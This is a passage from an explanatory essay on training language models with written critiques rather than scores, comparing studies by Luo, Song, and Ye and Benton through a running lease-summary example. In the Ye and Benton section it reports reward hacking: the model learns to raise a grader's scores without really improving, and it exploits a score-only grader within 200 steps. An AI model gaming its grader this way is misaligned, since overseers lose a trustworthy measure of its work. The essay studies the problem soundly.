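Suppose 20% of a model's lease summaries are accurate. Tenants write "accurate and complete" about 90% of the accurate ones and, because they don't always check, about 5% of the others. A model that has learned these patterns perfectly and sees "accurate and complete" before the request will write an accurate summary with probability

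(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

The training has three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-7B writes eight answers to each question. The program discards questions on which all eight were right or all were wrong, and keeps one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
2. GPT-5-nano writes a critique of each answer, and the model trains on the answers and critiques together.
3. The model answers more questions with praise in front of them. GPT-5-nano critiques these new answers, and the model trains on each one with the critique it really received. This step then repeats.

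Most of the improvement came from the third step. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the second step and to 38.7% after the third. Reinforcement learning on scores from the same GPT-5-nano reached 38.4%. On three tests of general reasoning, the method achieved 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best score-based method.

This tie shows that training on critiques is feasible. It is only weak evidence about whether the critiques preserved information that scores lose, because a right-or-wrong label on a mathematics problem already contains most of what matters.

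The method also depends on scores more than its title suggests. The first step selects answers by their correctness labels, and GPT-5-nano's scores determine which critiques count as praise. Luo and colleagues found that praise for conciseness made answers shorter and shorter, which destabilised the training. They then filtered out praise about length, a coding decision they could make only after seeing the problem.

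### Learning from the revised answer

Luo and colleagues' method makes poor use of the tenant's correction, because the model would train on the faulty summary, with the complaint as input, and would never practise writing "60 days". Writing a revised summary would use the correction, so Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, let the model answer, read a critique of its answer and try again.

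Users want a good answer without having to write a critique first. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts mostly improved the second one, so the researchers developed two methods to transfer the benefit to the first attempt.

In self-distillation, the model trains to write the revised answer directly from the original question. Each revised answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first summaries were right, the average is 0.25. A correct revision then gets a weight of +0.75, which makes the model more likely to write it, and an incorrect one gets −0.25. If each revision were compared with the other revisions instead, the model would learn nothing when the critiques worked best, because eight correct revisions would all get a weight of zero.

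In feedback modelling, the model trains on rewards as usual and also learns to predict the critique, word by word, from the question and its own answer. To predict a critique such as "it says 30 days' notice when the lease says 60", the model has to compare the summary with the lease, a skill that should also help it write summaries. It can later critique and revise its own answers, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

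A large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B learned from them. The results below are for first attempts, without any critique:

| Task | Rewards only, one attempt | Self distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (trained on the DAPO problems) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
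| LitBench (stories, scored from 1 to 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (scored from 1 to 10) | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This is the most direct evidence that the content of a critique helps, because only the feedback text changed.

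It does not show how much of the help came from a larger model supplying information the smaller one lacked. A tenant can report a wrong figure but may be unable to explain how to write a better summary. Both methods still need a numerical reward, which in self-distillation determines whether the model should imitate a revision or avoid it.

### Teaching the grader

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses written feedback to improve a grader. The language model still trains on the grader's scores, so the method still converts feedback to a number. Its advantage is that one critique can influence the scores of many later answers.

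A small model grades the language model's answers during training. Eventually the language model learns to get higher grades without improving in an expert's judgment. The researchers then collect the expert's critiques of its latest answers, update the grader and continue training. Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert for Qwen3-8B's short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety experiments.

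Ye and Benton first trained each language model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. They then measured what share of that improvement other methods achieved:

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback used to improve it | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric written from the expert's critiques | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
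| Further training on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Writing a better rubric is the closest of these to improving a codebook, but for Haiku it did not improve on the original grader. Training the grader on the full text worked much better.

The researchers also trained a grader only on the expert's scores, using as many samples as in their largest experiment with full critiques. The language model learned to exploit this grader within 200 training steps of each update. The grader trained on full critiques was much more robust, even though the researchers updated it only every 800 steps. In a smaller experiment, a grader trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both, at about 80%, so the scores seem to have added little once the grader had the critiques.

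Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change, but the gap between the score-only grader and the others is large enough to take seriously.

### The learner as coder

The argument for these methods is that the model receives the full critique. The table shows how each method would use one phrase from the lease critique, "it says 30 days' notice when the lease says 60".

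| Method | Who wrote the feedback in the experiments | What becomes of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | People | One matching argument, then part of a yes-or-no bonus |
| EnGRICH | People | A written point with both figures, then a mark, then part of a score |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | A description of a faulty summary |
| Song and colleagues, self distillation | Qwen3-235B | A correction that the model can make in its revised summary |
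| Song and colleagues, feedback modelling | Qwen3-235B | Words that the model learns to predict |
| Ye and Benton | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | Text that the grader learns from, then part of a score |

In the methods of Luo et al. and Song et al., no codebook removes the "60" before training. The learner still has to infer what the critique implies, and it can lose information in that step. The data-processing inequality applies there too.

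A model revising its summary after reading the tenant's critique would probably change 30 to 60 and add the deposit. The remark "A lawyer would catch that, but I wouldn't" is harder to act on. The model might put the notice period in bold, recommend a lawyer, use simpler words or ignore the remark. Each response treats the remark as a different kind of complaint, much as a coder does by choosing a code. If the revision earns a good reward, training reinforces that interpretation. Other people could dispute a human coder's code, but training leaves only small changes to billions of weights, so there are no written rules to publish and no κ to report.

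It is still possible to test the learner's reading through its behaviour. Luo and colleagues put different critiques in front of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, and compared the answers:

| Critique in front of the question | Correct answers | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for accuracy, clarity and conciseness | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct and readable, but too wordy | 61.1% | 46.3% |
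| Correct and clear, but with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The model had clearly learned to tell the critiques apart, but accuracy ranged from 53.9% to 68.5% across the three that call the answer correct. The one that complained about unnecessary code made wrong answers more likely, even though it called the answer correct. Perhaps answers with a lot of code were more often wrong in the training data, or the model treated any complaint as a sign of a worse answer. Either way, the model had mixed up correctness and conciseness, which a codebook would have kept separate. The researchers tried only one critique of each kind, so other wording might give different results.

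A developer could run a similar test on revisions by removing the remark about the deposit from the lease critique, asking for a new revision, and checking whether anything else had changed. If two people coded the changes independently, the developer could again calculate an agreement statistic, but it would measure agreement about the learner's behaviour rather than about the critique.

### Cost and mistakes

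The comparisons by Song and colleagues and by Ye and Benton suggest that text is more useful than a verdict or a score alone. But models wrote all the feedback in those experiments, and models write at length, stay on topic and follow instructions. Luo and colleagues also tested critiques in the style of an ordinary user. These raised accuracy in mathematics from 27.0% to 32.8%, which is encouraging, though critiques in the style of a professional reviewer raised it to 35.3%. However, GPT-5-nano wrote both versions, and its imitation of a hurried user may contain fewer real misunderstandings than an actual user's remarks.

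Human critiques would also be expensive at this scale. The main version of Luo and colleagues' third step uses 2,048 questions per round with four answers each, so every round needs 8,192 new critiques. Ten rounds would need about as many as all of HelpSteer3, which took more than 7,000 annotators. Ye and Benton's smallest experiment with further training of the grader needed 3,000 critiques to start and 1,500 more for each update, which a team of specialists could realistically write. EnGRICH needs no new critiques during training, but it relies on the assumption that reasons from HelpSteer3's annotators also suit other people's preferences.

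Keeping the full text also keeps its mistakes. Suppose the tenant had misread the lease and written that it requires 90 days' notice. The code "factual error" would have dropped the false figure and still been right, because 30 days is wrong. In self distillation, the model would probably write "90 days" in its revision. A reward based on checking the lease would penalize that revision, but if the reward came from a judge who relied on the tenant's word, the model would learn the mistake.

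Feedback modelling has no such check on the critique. The HelpSteer3 annotator who wrongly complained that a program did not reverse words would teach the model to make the same complaint about working code. In Wang and colleagues' method, a generated critique could earn the bonus for repeating that complaint. HelpSteer3 has up to three critiques of each answer, so a developer could look for contradictions between them before training. That would again require someone to code what each critique claims.

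Shared mistakes do more harm than isolated ones, as they do with labels. In the example with Bayes' rule, tenants praised 5% of inaccurate summaries. If a confident tone raised this to 30%, putting "accurate and complete" in front of the request would produce an accurate summary with probability

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

instead of 0.82. The model would have learned perfectly what tenants mean by the phrase, including that they say it about summaries they haven't checked.

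Letting the learner interpret critiques is therefore safest when the result can be checked against something other than the critique. A notice period can be compared with the lease, and a puzzle answer with the known solution, so the reward can correct a misreading. Critiques of tone or severity are the ones codebooks handle worst, and they are often the only evidence of what the tenant wanted, so the reward will not correct a learner that misreads them.
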